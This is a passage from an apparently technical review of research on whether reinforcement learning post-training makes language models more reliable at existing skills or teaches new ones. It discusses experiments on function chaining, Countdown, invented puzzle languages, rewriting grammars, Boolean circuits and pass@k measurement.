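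The main weakness of this experiment is its starting point. Llama's pretraining data included a lot of code, where nested function calls are common, so the model may already have had some general ability to follow them. The first stage then trained it on problems with only one function, which may have taught it to ignore any others. Reinforcement learning may have partly undone this habit. However, rejection fine-tuning on pairs should also have helped undo it, and that reached only 15%.

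The results at a depth of three are also weaker evidence than they look. The paper gives the model's accuracy before it was trained on pairs as near zero in one place and 5% in another. If it was 5% on every problem, the model would already have solved about 96% of them within 64 attempts, and the later gain would be sharpening. The results on five-function chains are better evidence that coverage grew, but the trained model still fails most of those chains in a single attempt.

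### Longer chains and new combinations

A model might solve longer chains by repeating a step it has learned, without combining skills in a new way. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) distinguish repetition from new combinations in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They write each Countdown solution as a pattern, so that 9/3 + 1 becomes A/B + C, and train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers.

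To test for new combinations, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A/B + C from the training data, along with every four-number pattern that extends it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use the missing patterns, starting with the three-number one. Before training, the model could write expressions of this form, but it very rarely did so for puzzles that needed them, even when given 512 times the training budget. Training therefore improved the model's skill at choosing when to use a pattern.

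The models also improved on larger puzzles than they had practised on. The share of five-number puzzles solved within 32 attempts rose from 2% to 68% for the smallest model and from 8% to 75% for the largest. For six-number puzzles, it rose from 1% to 41% for the smallest and from 2% to 45% for the largest. Making the model larger helped only a little. The 75% and 45% come from the largest model's best point in training, and its five-number score had fallen to 61% by the end.

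Some combinations were harder to learn than others of the same length. The puzzle 8/(3 − 8/3) = 24 has the pattern A/(B − C/D), where the model must start writing the division before it has worked out the divisor. When the smallest model used a four-number pattern whose last step is a division, it was correct 61% of the time with the complicated part on the right, 77% with it on the left, and 88% with the work split evenly. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning learned the patterns in a different order, so the difficulty does not come from the puzzles alone.

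Park and colleagues say their results could mean either that training sharpened old abilities or that it created new ones. Their main coverage tests stop at 32 attempts, too few to show that a model could not solve a problem. But the test with missing patterns shows that a model can learn to apply a combination without having practised it.

### From no successes to nearly all

In both of these experiments, the starting model already solved some of the training problems, so reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried it on puzzles that the starting model never solved. The puzzles come from DELTA, their collection of programming problems, and are based on *Manufactoria*, a browser game in which players build factories that sort robots.

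Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for describing factories that process robots, so no solutions in it could have appeared in the pretraining data. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, written as letters, so BRRR means one blue section followed by three red ones. A machine can remove the front colour and route the robot according to that colour, or add a colour at the end. In the puzzle family called HAS, the factory must accept a robot exactly when its tape contains a given sequence.

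Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After training on 742 puzzles from the family, it solved all 100 held out for testing.

With no successes to reinforce, standard GRPO made no progress. Sun and colleagues therefore gave partial credit at first:

1. During a warm-up, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. This moved the model towards partly correct programs. It was not enough by itself, since progress stopped after about 100 steps with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.
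2. They then switched to a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 for anything else. For about 450 steps, the success rate stayed below 1%.
3. The success rate then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

Partial credit is flawed as a final goal because a useless program can score quite well. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is correct. The warm-up only had to make complete solutions frequent enough that some would earn the stricter reward.

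Rare successes could explain the long flat stretch before the jump. At each step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total. If one program in 10,000 was fully correct, 450 steps would have produced about 35 successes. GRPO gives rare successes extra weight, so even these few can make further successes more likely, and progress can then speed up quickly. Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long period with little visible progress. They saw similar jumps with a 14-billion-parameter model and on other problems.

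Putting earlier successful answers back into the training groups shortened the flat stretch before the jump but slowed the final climb. Adding feedback about failed tests to the model's answers also brought the jump forward but made training less stable.

Practice on some related puzzles could replace partial credit. Sun and colleagues trained the model on three basic families and then on one of two harder ones. After training on puzzles about matching repeated colour patterns, the model went on to master nearly all of the HAS family. Puzzles about reading the colours as binary numbers were about as difficult but did not prepare it for HAS. Finding a colour sequence has much more in common with matching patterns than with comparing numbers, so the model seems to have needed a relevant skill to build on.

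The method also failed on PREPEND, another puzzle family. The factory has to put new colours at the front of the tape, but its machines can only add colours at the end, so a solution has to move the old colours behind the new ones. The share of tests passed rose a little during the warm-up, but no program ever passed them all.

Sun and colleagues tested the limits of transfer with a more ordinary programming task. The model had to write code that predicts the position of an object bouncing inside a moving or rotating container. It trained for 300 steps on six basic kinds of scene, and its success rate on them jumped to about 70% around step 200. On new scenes, the results depended on how they differed from the training scenes:

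- On harder versions of the same scenes, success was 50% to 75% at the next level of difficulty, 15% to 50% at the one after, and under 10% at the hardest level they tested after training.
- On scenes that combined two kinds of motion from separate training problems, it was 60% to 70%, compared with almost none before training.
- On scenes with special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly, it stayed near zero.

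Sun and colleagues think the combined scenes were manageable because a program can often join two pieces of simulation code without needing a new idea. They think the model failed on repeating motion because those problems need a different kind of solution, one that uses the regularity. That explanation is plausible but not certain, because a sufficiently accurate simulator would also handle repeating motion. The repeating-motion tests also used a different question format and checked whether the program's timing stayed accurate over many cycles.

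The jump from 0% to 100% is the most striking result on this side of the debate. The starting model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, so its average chance of success was probably below about one in 4,000. However, HAS is one of the easier families, and one failed answer suggests that the model already knew part of the method. In that answer, the model tries to build a factory that tracks how much of BRRR it has found, which is the right approach. But the factory rejects the robot at the first mismatch instead of continuing to search, and the answer omits labels that the invented language requires. The trained model's answer uses the same general plan with correct labels and correct routes after a mismatch. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning the rules of an unfamiliar language, in addition to learning how to solve the puzzle.

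### Shortcuts in an invented grammar

These experiments started from models with huge and partly unknown pretraining data, so the models may already have had the decisive skill. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, raise this objection to the work of Yuan and colleagues and avoid the problem by training a small model from scratch on data they generated themselves.

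Abdulsalam and colleagues used strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. For example, if the rules allow ae to become c and bc to become a, a model can reduce bae to bc, and then to a. They pretrained their model on chains of such single steps, some shortening the string and others lengthening it, and then used GRPO to train it to reduce a long string to a single target letter.

The model had to write out every step in an answer of at most 256 tokens. An ordinary solution fits within this limit at level 1, but each further level adds a step, so ordinary solutions are too long from level 2 onward. The reward depended on the format and the final letter, not on whether each step followed the rules, so an invalid shortcut could earn a reward if it ended with the right letter.

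| Level | Ordinary steps over the limit | Pretrained model, pass@64 | Pretrained model, pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on levels 1 to 3. Because the rules are known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could classify every step it wrote. Many were valid shortcuts that never appeared in pretraining. Some combined consecutive steps, such as rewriting bae directly as a. Others combined independent steps, such as turning dffae into bc by replacing dff with b and ae with c in a single step.

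These shortcuts appeared in stages. Early in training, successful answers used mostly ordinary steps. Shortcuts that combine consecutive steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered ordinary steps by about iteration 12,500. Shortcuts that combine independent steps came later. By the end, most uses of consecutive-step shortcuts repeated ones the model had found earlier in training, so it had built up a collection of methods rather than relying on a lucky guess each time.

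For reinforcement learning to establish shortcuts, the model also needed practice during pretraining at taking a few shortening steps in a row. Knowing each rule separately was not enough. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining data favored shortening steps, and when these were rare, shortcuts never became established. In a control experiment, they made shortening steps as common as in a more successful run but scattered them more, so that fewer came in a row. The resulting model behaved much like one that had seen fewer shortening steps.

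The main weakness here is the definition of difficulty. A level 5 problem is hard because the ordinary solution needs more than the 256 tokens allowed, and the pretrained model's results with a longer limit are not reported. The model may have lacked a compact way to write solutions more than a way to find them. Still, it solved only 62.5% of level 1 problems in 1,024 attempts, so the length limit was not its only obstacle. Each level also has only 16 problems, which makes the figures coarse.

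### Why failed answers help

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model by rejection fine-tuning on the same kinds of problems. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, while the model trained with GRPO kept improving. The copy produced many new shortcuts, but most were invalid, whereas the GRPO model increasingly favored valid ones.

Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate successful answers in full, including any invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also learns from whole answers, without identifying which step caused a success, but it compares successes with failures on the same problem. Bad steps usually appear in many of the failures, so GRPO penalizes them.

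To see how this works, take a group of G answers, of which n are correct. A particular kind of step appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Each correct answer has an advantage of √((G − n)/n), and each wrong one has an advantage of −√(n/(G − n)). Adding up the advantages of all the answers that contain the step gives

√(n(G − n)) · (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the factor in front is positive, so the sign depends on whether the step is more common among the correct answers or the wrong ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues used groups of four. Suppose two of the four answers are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of these and in both wrong answers. The difference in brackets is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the two correct answers, so the model would learn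 to imitate the shortcut from one of them.

This calculation leaves out some details of the algorithm, such as the limit on the size of each update. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the first step of rejection fine-tuning would point in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, so rejection fine-tuning doesn't always push a model in the wrong direction. The difference comes from training repeatedly on small samples, where the model copies harmless-looking mistakes that then turn up in its next round of answers. This fits the copy's fast start and later plateau, and may help explain why imitation did so badly in the experiment with text functions.

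### The same test with a pretrained language model

Shortcuts in the letter grammar are fixed strings, so the small model might have memorized the useful ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false values through operations called gates. The model had to simplify each circuit step by step within 128 tokens. An XOR gate, written ⊕, outputs "true" if exactly one of its two inputs is true, so B ⊕ B is always false and A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) reduces to A. An ordinary solution removes one gate at a time, while a shortcut goes directly to A.

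Qwen3-4B had probably seen such simplifications in pretraining, so the researchers replaced the gate names with arbitrary symbols. They taught the model what the symbols meant using examples that removed one gate at a time, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers.

Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose ordinary solution fitted within the limit, but very few of the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at the four harder levels within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions contained at least one valid shortcut, and a step-by-step check found no invalid ones. The model is far from reliable at the two hardest levels, but the results show that the effect is not confined to tiny models trained from scratch.

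Abdulsalam and colleagues then looked at which kinds of shortcut the model used. X and Y stand for any expression, ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not".

| Shortcut | Needed during GRPO | Correct uses in test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

None of the four shortcuts had appeared in the worked examples, and the model cannot have memorized complete strings, because variable names changed from circuit to circuit. The model also applied the third shortcut, which training never required, but this shortcut closely resembles the first two because the part in brackets has a fixed value in all three. It never used the fourth, which works for a different reason. The new skill extended to closely related shortcuts but was not a general understanding of how to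 simplify circuits.

### Whether a recombination is new

Someone who holds the sharpening view can accept all these results and argue that they support it. The model with text functions had already learned every function, and the small grammar model had learned every rule. The grammar model also needed pretraining on sequences of reductions. Sun and colleagues needed partial credit or closely related puzzles to get started. On this view, reinforcement learning rearranges parts learned in earlier training, and the results show how useful that can be.

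Yuan and colleagues answer that people often acquire skills this way too, citing the psychologist John Anderson, who argued in 1982 that people form new skills by combining old ones and then making the combination automatic. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare the process to how chess players learn to see familiar groups of pieces as single units, and how mathematicians turn a long derivation into a lemma and then use it as one step. Few people would say that a student who has learned to add and multiply can already do long multiplication.

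Computer programs and formal proofs are a good argument against requiring every part of a new skill to be new. Any program is built from a small set of basic instructions, and any formal proof from a small set of permitted steps. If combining existing parts in a new way could never count as new, hardly any program or proof would be new.

But the comparison with people cannot show that a particular combination was absent before reinforcement learning. Llama may already have been able to handle nested functions without showing it. The grammar experiment rules out such a hidden ability more convincingly, because the researchers created all the pretraining data and the pretrained model failed every attempt at the two hardest levels.

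A recombination can be a new ability if ability means what a model can reliably do within a realistic number of attempts. The HAS puzzles meet this standard most clearly, with no successes in 128 attempts before training and near-perfect results on unseen puzzles afterwards. The longest text chains and the hardest circuits meet only half of it, because training brought them within practical reach but the model still does not solve them reliably. These results don't show that reinforcement learning will find every useful combination. The PREPEND puzzles and the last circuit shortcut remained unsolved, at least one other study failed to find composition from scratch, and none of these experiments trained agents that use tools over many turns.

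The steps a model can already perform limit what training can build, but do not determine it. Before reinforcement learning, the model with text functions and the circuit model could each perform the single steps but usually failed to combine them. Testing each step separately would have shown that both models could perform the steps, but not which combinations they would later master.

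## The view that it depends on the starting model and the training tasks

The experiments that found sharpening and the ones that found new skills used different tasks and different starting models. Several groups of researchers therefore argue that reinforcement learning can do either, depending on how often the model already succeeds at the training tasks. If the model solves a task in a fair share of its attempts, training mostly makes it more reliable. If the model never solves it, training has no success to reinforce. Training can add an ability when pretraining did not cover the task but the model occasionally solves it because it has the component skills.

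### When every answer in a group is wrong

GRPO compares the answers in a group with one another, so a group of wrong answers gives it nothing to reinforce. If w is the chance that one answer is correct and G is the number of answers in the group, the chance that all of them are wrong is (1 − w)^G. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, works this out for groups of eight:

| Chance that one answer is correct (w) | Groups of eight with no correct answer |
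|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% |

At w = 1%, a problem has to come up about 13 times on average before one of its groups contains a correct answer. A group of 230 answers would contain at least one correct answer 90% of the time, but would take almost 30 times as much sampling.

Groups in which every answer is right have the same problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers as 1 − (1 − w)^G − w^G. The chance is highest when w is one half, which makes over 99% of groups of eight mixed. When w is 1% or 99%, only 7.7% are mixed.

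They also calculate that if 256 independent attempts at a problem all fail, w could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. So during training, the model would still occasionally solve some of the problems that researchers count as unsolved after 256 attempts.

Updates from other problems can still raise or lower w, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. The view explains both losses and gains by whether these updates raise or lower w.

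### How rare correct solutions disappear

Zhou uses the calculation to explain why base models overtake trained ones when both get many attempts. The losses should occur on what he calls boundary problems, which the base model solves in under 10% of single attempts but has a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256, so w is between about 0.2% and 10%.

Exact optimisation of the training objective would not lose these solutions, because it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), where β is the penalty weight, however small those odds are. With β = 0.1, a 1% chance would rise to 99.6%. Actual training has only a few sampled answers to go on, and Zhou describes how it can go wrong:

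1. Most groups on a boundary problem contain no correct answer, so they push the model neither towards the rare solution nor away from it.
2. Easier problems produce plenty of mixed groups in the meantime. The resulting updates make the model's answers less varied on all problems, including the boundary problem.
3. If this lowers the chance of the rare solution, the next success takes longer to appear. At w = 0.2%, the average wait is 63 groups instead of 13.

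If a model loses a solution that it had a 1% chance of producing, its chance of solving that problem falls by one percentage point with one attempt, but by 92 points with 256 attempts. Such losses on many hard problems would produce the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found.

The weak point in this explanation is timing. A problem usually comes up many times during training, so a solution that the model produces 1% of the time should eventually appear and earn a reward. The solution disappears only if its probability falls far enough before then. Zhou acknowledges not following individual problems through training to check this.

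Zhou's experimental figures also need checking. He trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model three times and reports that coverage at 256 attempts fell only from 69.1% to 68.3% overall, but by 39 points on boundary problems. One table lists an average of 654 lost boundary problems, while another lists 201 lost problems of all kinds. These figures cannot both be right if they describe the same 3,000 problems. His averages for the base and GRPO models also match, to the decimal, those that Yue and colleagues published for step 150 of their own run, although Zhou trained for 1,000 steps. His argument does not depend on these numbers, but they add little support to it.

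Zhou also proposes a remedy, which samples eight answers from the base model before training on a problem. If none is correct, the method ignores the reward and penalises the model for moving away from the base model on that problem. Otherwise, training goes ahead as usual. He reports higher scores than with ordinary GRPO, both with one attempt (29.0% against 25.1%) and with 256 (73.0% against 68.3%). The method preserves the base model's rare solutions but does not find new ones.

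### Solutions that the model no longer starts

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026; a different Zhou) gives better evidence on how solutions disappear. Zhou and Li used the number game Countdown, for which a program can list every valid solution. For example, a player can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 by writing 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operation, so these two are in the same group because both start with "4 ×".

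They trained a pretrained-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters using PPO and tested it on 150 new puzzles:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all valid solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Coverage rose and then fell. The final model had more coverage than the base model but about a third less than the model at step 50. A study of this run could therefore report growth or shrinkage, depending on its baseline and on when training stopped. The early rise does not show that the model learned new arithmetic, since fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid format.

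To find where solutions were lost, Zhou and Li measured how much training had lowered the probability of each part of valid solutions. The drop per token was 16 times as large before the first arithmetic operation as after it. In a second series of models, trained with GRPO, the ratio was 11 to 1.

They then wrote the opening for the model, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let it continue. The final PPO model completed a solution with the chosen opening in 21.2% of attempts with this help, compared with 1.8% without it. The model from step 50 completed one in only 11.3% of attempts with the same help. Training had made the model better at finishing these solutions, even though it now rarely started them on its own.

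This fits the idea that success on some problems changes how a model approaches all of them. An opening that often works becomes more common even on puzzles that need a different one. It also means that a solution can stop appearing in hundreds of samples even though the model can still carry it out. When Zhou and Li blended some of the final model's later layers with the same layers from step 50, the model found 37% more of the valid solutions without losing single-attempt accuracy. In longer mathematics problems, the first step still mattered most, but the later steps also became a bottleneck.

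### Building up success one step at a time

The no-signal calculation rules out learning very rare behavior only if training rewards nothing but the complete task. Suppose a task takes five steps, and the model gets each step right 5% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 times in 10 million. With groups of eight attempts, only about one group in 400,000 would contain a success.

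Each step by itself is much easier to learn. At a 5% success rate, about a third of groups of eight contain a correct answer, so GRPO has something to reinforce. As the steps improve, the chance of completing the whole task rises much faster:

| Success at each step | Success at all five steps | Groups of eight with at least one full success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00003% | 0.0003% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
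| 50% | 3.1% | 22% |
| 80% | 33% | 96% |
| 95% | 77% | over 99.9% |

Once each step succeeds half the time, the model completes the full task often enough to train on a reward for the final answer alone. Raising each step's success rate from 5% to 80%, a factor of 16, makes success on the full task about a million times as likely.

This example fits both sides of the dispute. Training only made the model more likely to take steps it could already take, which is sharpening. But the starting model would have had about a 1 in 12,500 chance of completing the whole task in 256 attempts, while the trained model completes it in a single attempt a third of the time. With a little more training it would do so reliably, which is a new ability under any realistic sampling budget.

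The build-up requires some way of rewarding progress before the model can do the whole task. Easier tasks that need only one or two of the steps can provide this, and so can partial credit, as in the warm-up that got a model started on the robot-factory puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Without either, the first row of the table describes the entire training run.

The calculation also assumes that a model performs a step as well in the middle of a longer task as it does in isolation. Experiments on combined skills show that this assumption is often false.

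### Practice just beyond what pretraining covered

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested how hard the training problems should be. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on computer-generated word problems, such as working out the number of animals in a zoo from clues about other quantities. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations a problem required, and pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations.

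They then ran GRPO on problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. In their tests, they counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, so lucky guesses could not raise the scores.

On problems with 2–10 operations, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern. On longer problems, training with 11–14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The gains extended to problems with 15–20 operations, which the base model almost never solved and this training did not include. The gains disappeared when the training problems were already well covered by pretraining or were far too hard.

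The base model could solve some of the problems with 11–14 operations within 128 attempts, so part of the improvement there is sharpening. The gains at 15–20 operations are better evidence of a new ability. As in the five-step example, practice on tasks the model can already manage makes longer ones possible.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the opposing results. Standard mathematics and coding tests cover material that is common in pretraining, so coverage has little room to grow, while the invented tasks leave plenty. This explains the result on MATH500, where Yue and colleagues' base model already solved 96% of the problems within 256 attempts. It doesn't fully explain Yue and colleagues' other results. The same model left about a third of its training problems unsolved after 256 attempts, so it had room to improve, but reinforcement learning still lowered its coverage.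 Perhaps no other problems in the training set prepared the model for the unsolved ones.

The pretraining data mattered even when the model had plenty of practice. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, such as a zoo, but included only two-operation problems from a second setting. They then used both settings equally in reinforcement learning. The skills did not carry over to the second setting when it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When it made up 1% or more, they carried over even to problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. Although 1% is a small share, it would be about 100 million tokens out of 10 billion.

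Ordinary prediction training beforehand can also make reinforcement learning more effective. With a fixed amount of computation, models that used some of it first for predicting the text of problems with 11–14 operations did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than models that used all of it for reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving credit for correct steps, which raised single-attempt accuracy on problems with 15–20 operations by 4–5%. A stricter reward, given only when the answer and every step were right, also helped, because it stopped rewarding right answers that came from wrong reasoning. More frequent rewards cannot explain this improvement, since the stricter rule made rewards rarer. A useful training signal therefore has to reward the right behaviour and appear often enough.

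### Choosing between methods the model has seen

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) shows the influence of both the starting model and the training problems in one experiment. The problems used arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by 11 counts, with arbitrary symbols in place of numbers. In some problems, the model had to work out the result of a series of operations from a starting value. In others, it had to work out the starting value from the result.

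A model can solve either kind by working forwards through the operations or by undoing them backwards, but forwards is easier for the first kind and backwards for the second. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions that used only forward reasoning, only backward reasoning, or a random mixture. These problems had two to five operations. They then ran GRPO on problems of the same length or on harder ones, and tested the models on problems with six to nine operations:

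| Methods in the worked solutions | Before GRPO | After GRPO on 2–5 operations | After GRPO on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Within about 40 training steps, the copy that had seen both methods learned to match the method to the problem. Neither of the other two copies discovered the method it had not seen, and both stayed poor at problems that needed it. The results also depended on how hard the training problems were. On problems that asked for the starting value, the backward-only copy improved from 38.9% to 96.0% after training on long problems, but fell to 25.6% after training on short ones.

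Before training, the forward-only copy would have scored highest on single-attempt accuracy. The mixed copy had more to gain because it could also use a second method.

### Adding worked solutions to the hardest problems

Cai and colleagues tried to turn the idea into a training method for public models, which they ran for three rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to each of about 1,950 mathematics problems, and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
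2. Have a teacher model write solutions to between 20 and 43 of the problems that the model solves very rarely or not at all, and fine-tune the model to imitate them.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes the unsolved ones but also enough solvable ones to produce rewards.

They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MATH500 and two years of AIME problems. Their method raised coverage at 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

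The experiment does not show how much of this gain came from reinforcement learning. A few dozen worked solutions are far fewer than distillation normally uses, but they may still have taught the models something that helped them on other problems. Testing the models after step 2, before any reinforcement learning, would help separate the two effects. A run that kept the selection of problems but left out the teacher's solutions would also help.

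Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One model had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, yet it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256 attempts. Many of its answers may have hit the length limit or been in a format the checker could not read. If so, part of its later improvement came from learning to finish its answers and format them correctly. The new method also did not always beat ordinary reinforcement learning, which reached higher coverage for Qwen3-8B on two of the three tests.

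### Why experiments on combined skills disagree

Yuan and colleagues found that a model which had learned single text functions could learn to chain them through reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result when they linked several of their arithmetic problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. A model whose fine-tuning included two-part problems improved substantially when trained with GRPO on problems with three to five parts. A model fine-tuned only on single problems did not improve, although it could solve the parts. They concluded that reinforcement learning strengthens the ability to combine skills but does not create it, and acknowledged that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

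The two experiments differ in how big a jump they required of the model. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs of functions, the shortest chains. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems of three or more parts, each with up to two operations. If their model almost never solved such problems at the start, it had few real successes to learn from. This explanation is an inference, since they give no starting success rate in their discussion. A training run that began with two-part problems would test it.

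Lucky guesses may also have made GRPO less effective. The answer to one of these arithmetic problems is always one of 11 symbols, so a random guess is right about 9% of the time, and 53% of groups of eight random guesses contain at least one right answer. GRPO would then reinforce lucky answers whose reasoning was no better than that of the wrong ones. This seems to have happened to the forward-only model on long problems that asked for the starting value, where it scored 10.7% before GRPO and 11.0% afterwards, both close to the rate for guessing. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a model was unlikely to guess the output of several text functions, so nearly every reward went to an answer that had combined them.

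*OMEGA*, a set of computer-generated mathematics problems, appears to be a stronger case against the idea that reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on pairs of separate skills, then tested it on problems that needed both. In one pairing, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial, and was then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

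Training often improved the separate skills a great deal. For example, accuracy on geometry problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. On problems that combined two skills, most gains were around 6 points or less, and the polynomial example did not improve. The two most successful pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and these gains mostly shrank or vanished when the researchers replaced one or both skills with similar ones.

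The *OMEGA* result agrees with Yuan and colleagues' findings more than it seems to. Their model also failed on chains of functions when reinforcement learning trained it only on single functions, and it improved after training on pairs. In *OMEGA*, no training problem required both skills, so GRPO never had a successful combination to reinforce.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of practice directly in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Their tasks involved updating stored data. In a single-step task, the model might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a multi-step task, it might then delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on one kind of task or the other,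 for the same number of training steps.

Practice on single steps improved those steps but carried over poorly to longer tasks, while practice on multi-step tasks improved both. The difference was greatest on a task that required the model to work out several intermediate results separately and then merge them. All versions of the model were almost perfect at the task's individual steps, but after single-step practice, accuracy on the full task quickly fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. Accuracy was much higher after multi-step practice, though it also fell sharply on larger problems.

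He and his colleagues give two reasons. Errors accumulate because one mistake spoils everything after it, and the model meets situations in the middle of a long task that never come up in separate exercises. A step that succeeds 80% of the time when practiced alone may therefore succeed much less often as the fourth step of five. Rewarding the steps separately is a start, but the model also needs practice on short sequences of them.

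The results on combined skills then form a fairly consistent pattern:

| Experiment | What reinforcement learning rewarded | Result on combined tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Little improvement |
| Yuan and colleagues | Pairs of functions | Large improvement, including on longer chains |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, no combinations in fine-tuning | Problems with 3–5 parts | No improvement |
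| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, two-part problems in fine-tuning | Problems with 3–5 parts | Large improvement |
| Sun and colleagues (*OMEGA*) | Separate skills | Little or no improvement in most cases |
| He and colleagues | Single steps | Little improvement |
| He and colleagues | Multi-step tasks | Large improvement |

Models learned to combine skills when training rewarded combinations within their reach. The experiments used different models and tasks, so other differences may have contributed. No one has a general way to tell in advance how large a jump a given model can make. The best available guide is the model's success rate on the training problems before training.

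*OMEGA* also contains problems on which practice with the familiar method does not help. In one example, the model learns to list cases to count the words that a set of letters can form. The test problems are too large for this and require counting all selections, then subtracting the invalid ones. After training, accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new method, and on one kind of matrix problem it fell from about 70% to about 40%. Training had rewarded the familiar method on problems where it worked, so it did not encourage the model to try other methods.

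## What repeated sampling can and cannot prove

Most of the evidence for all three views comes from pass@k, which can underestimate or overestimate what training adds. Lucky guesses raise the base model's score above its real ability, while a bad prompt or a strict answer format can hide some of that ability.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Automated graders for mathematics problems usually check only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average, and 1,024 guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. If base models catch up with trained models by guessing, the crossing curves provide little evidence about reasoning.

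*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It counts an attempt as a success only if the final answer is correct and so is the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B, which has had only pretraining, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. The ordinary pass@k curves crossed, as they did in the work of Yue and colleagues. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

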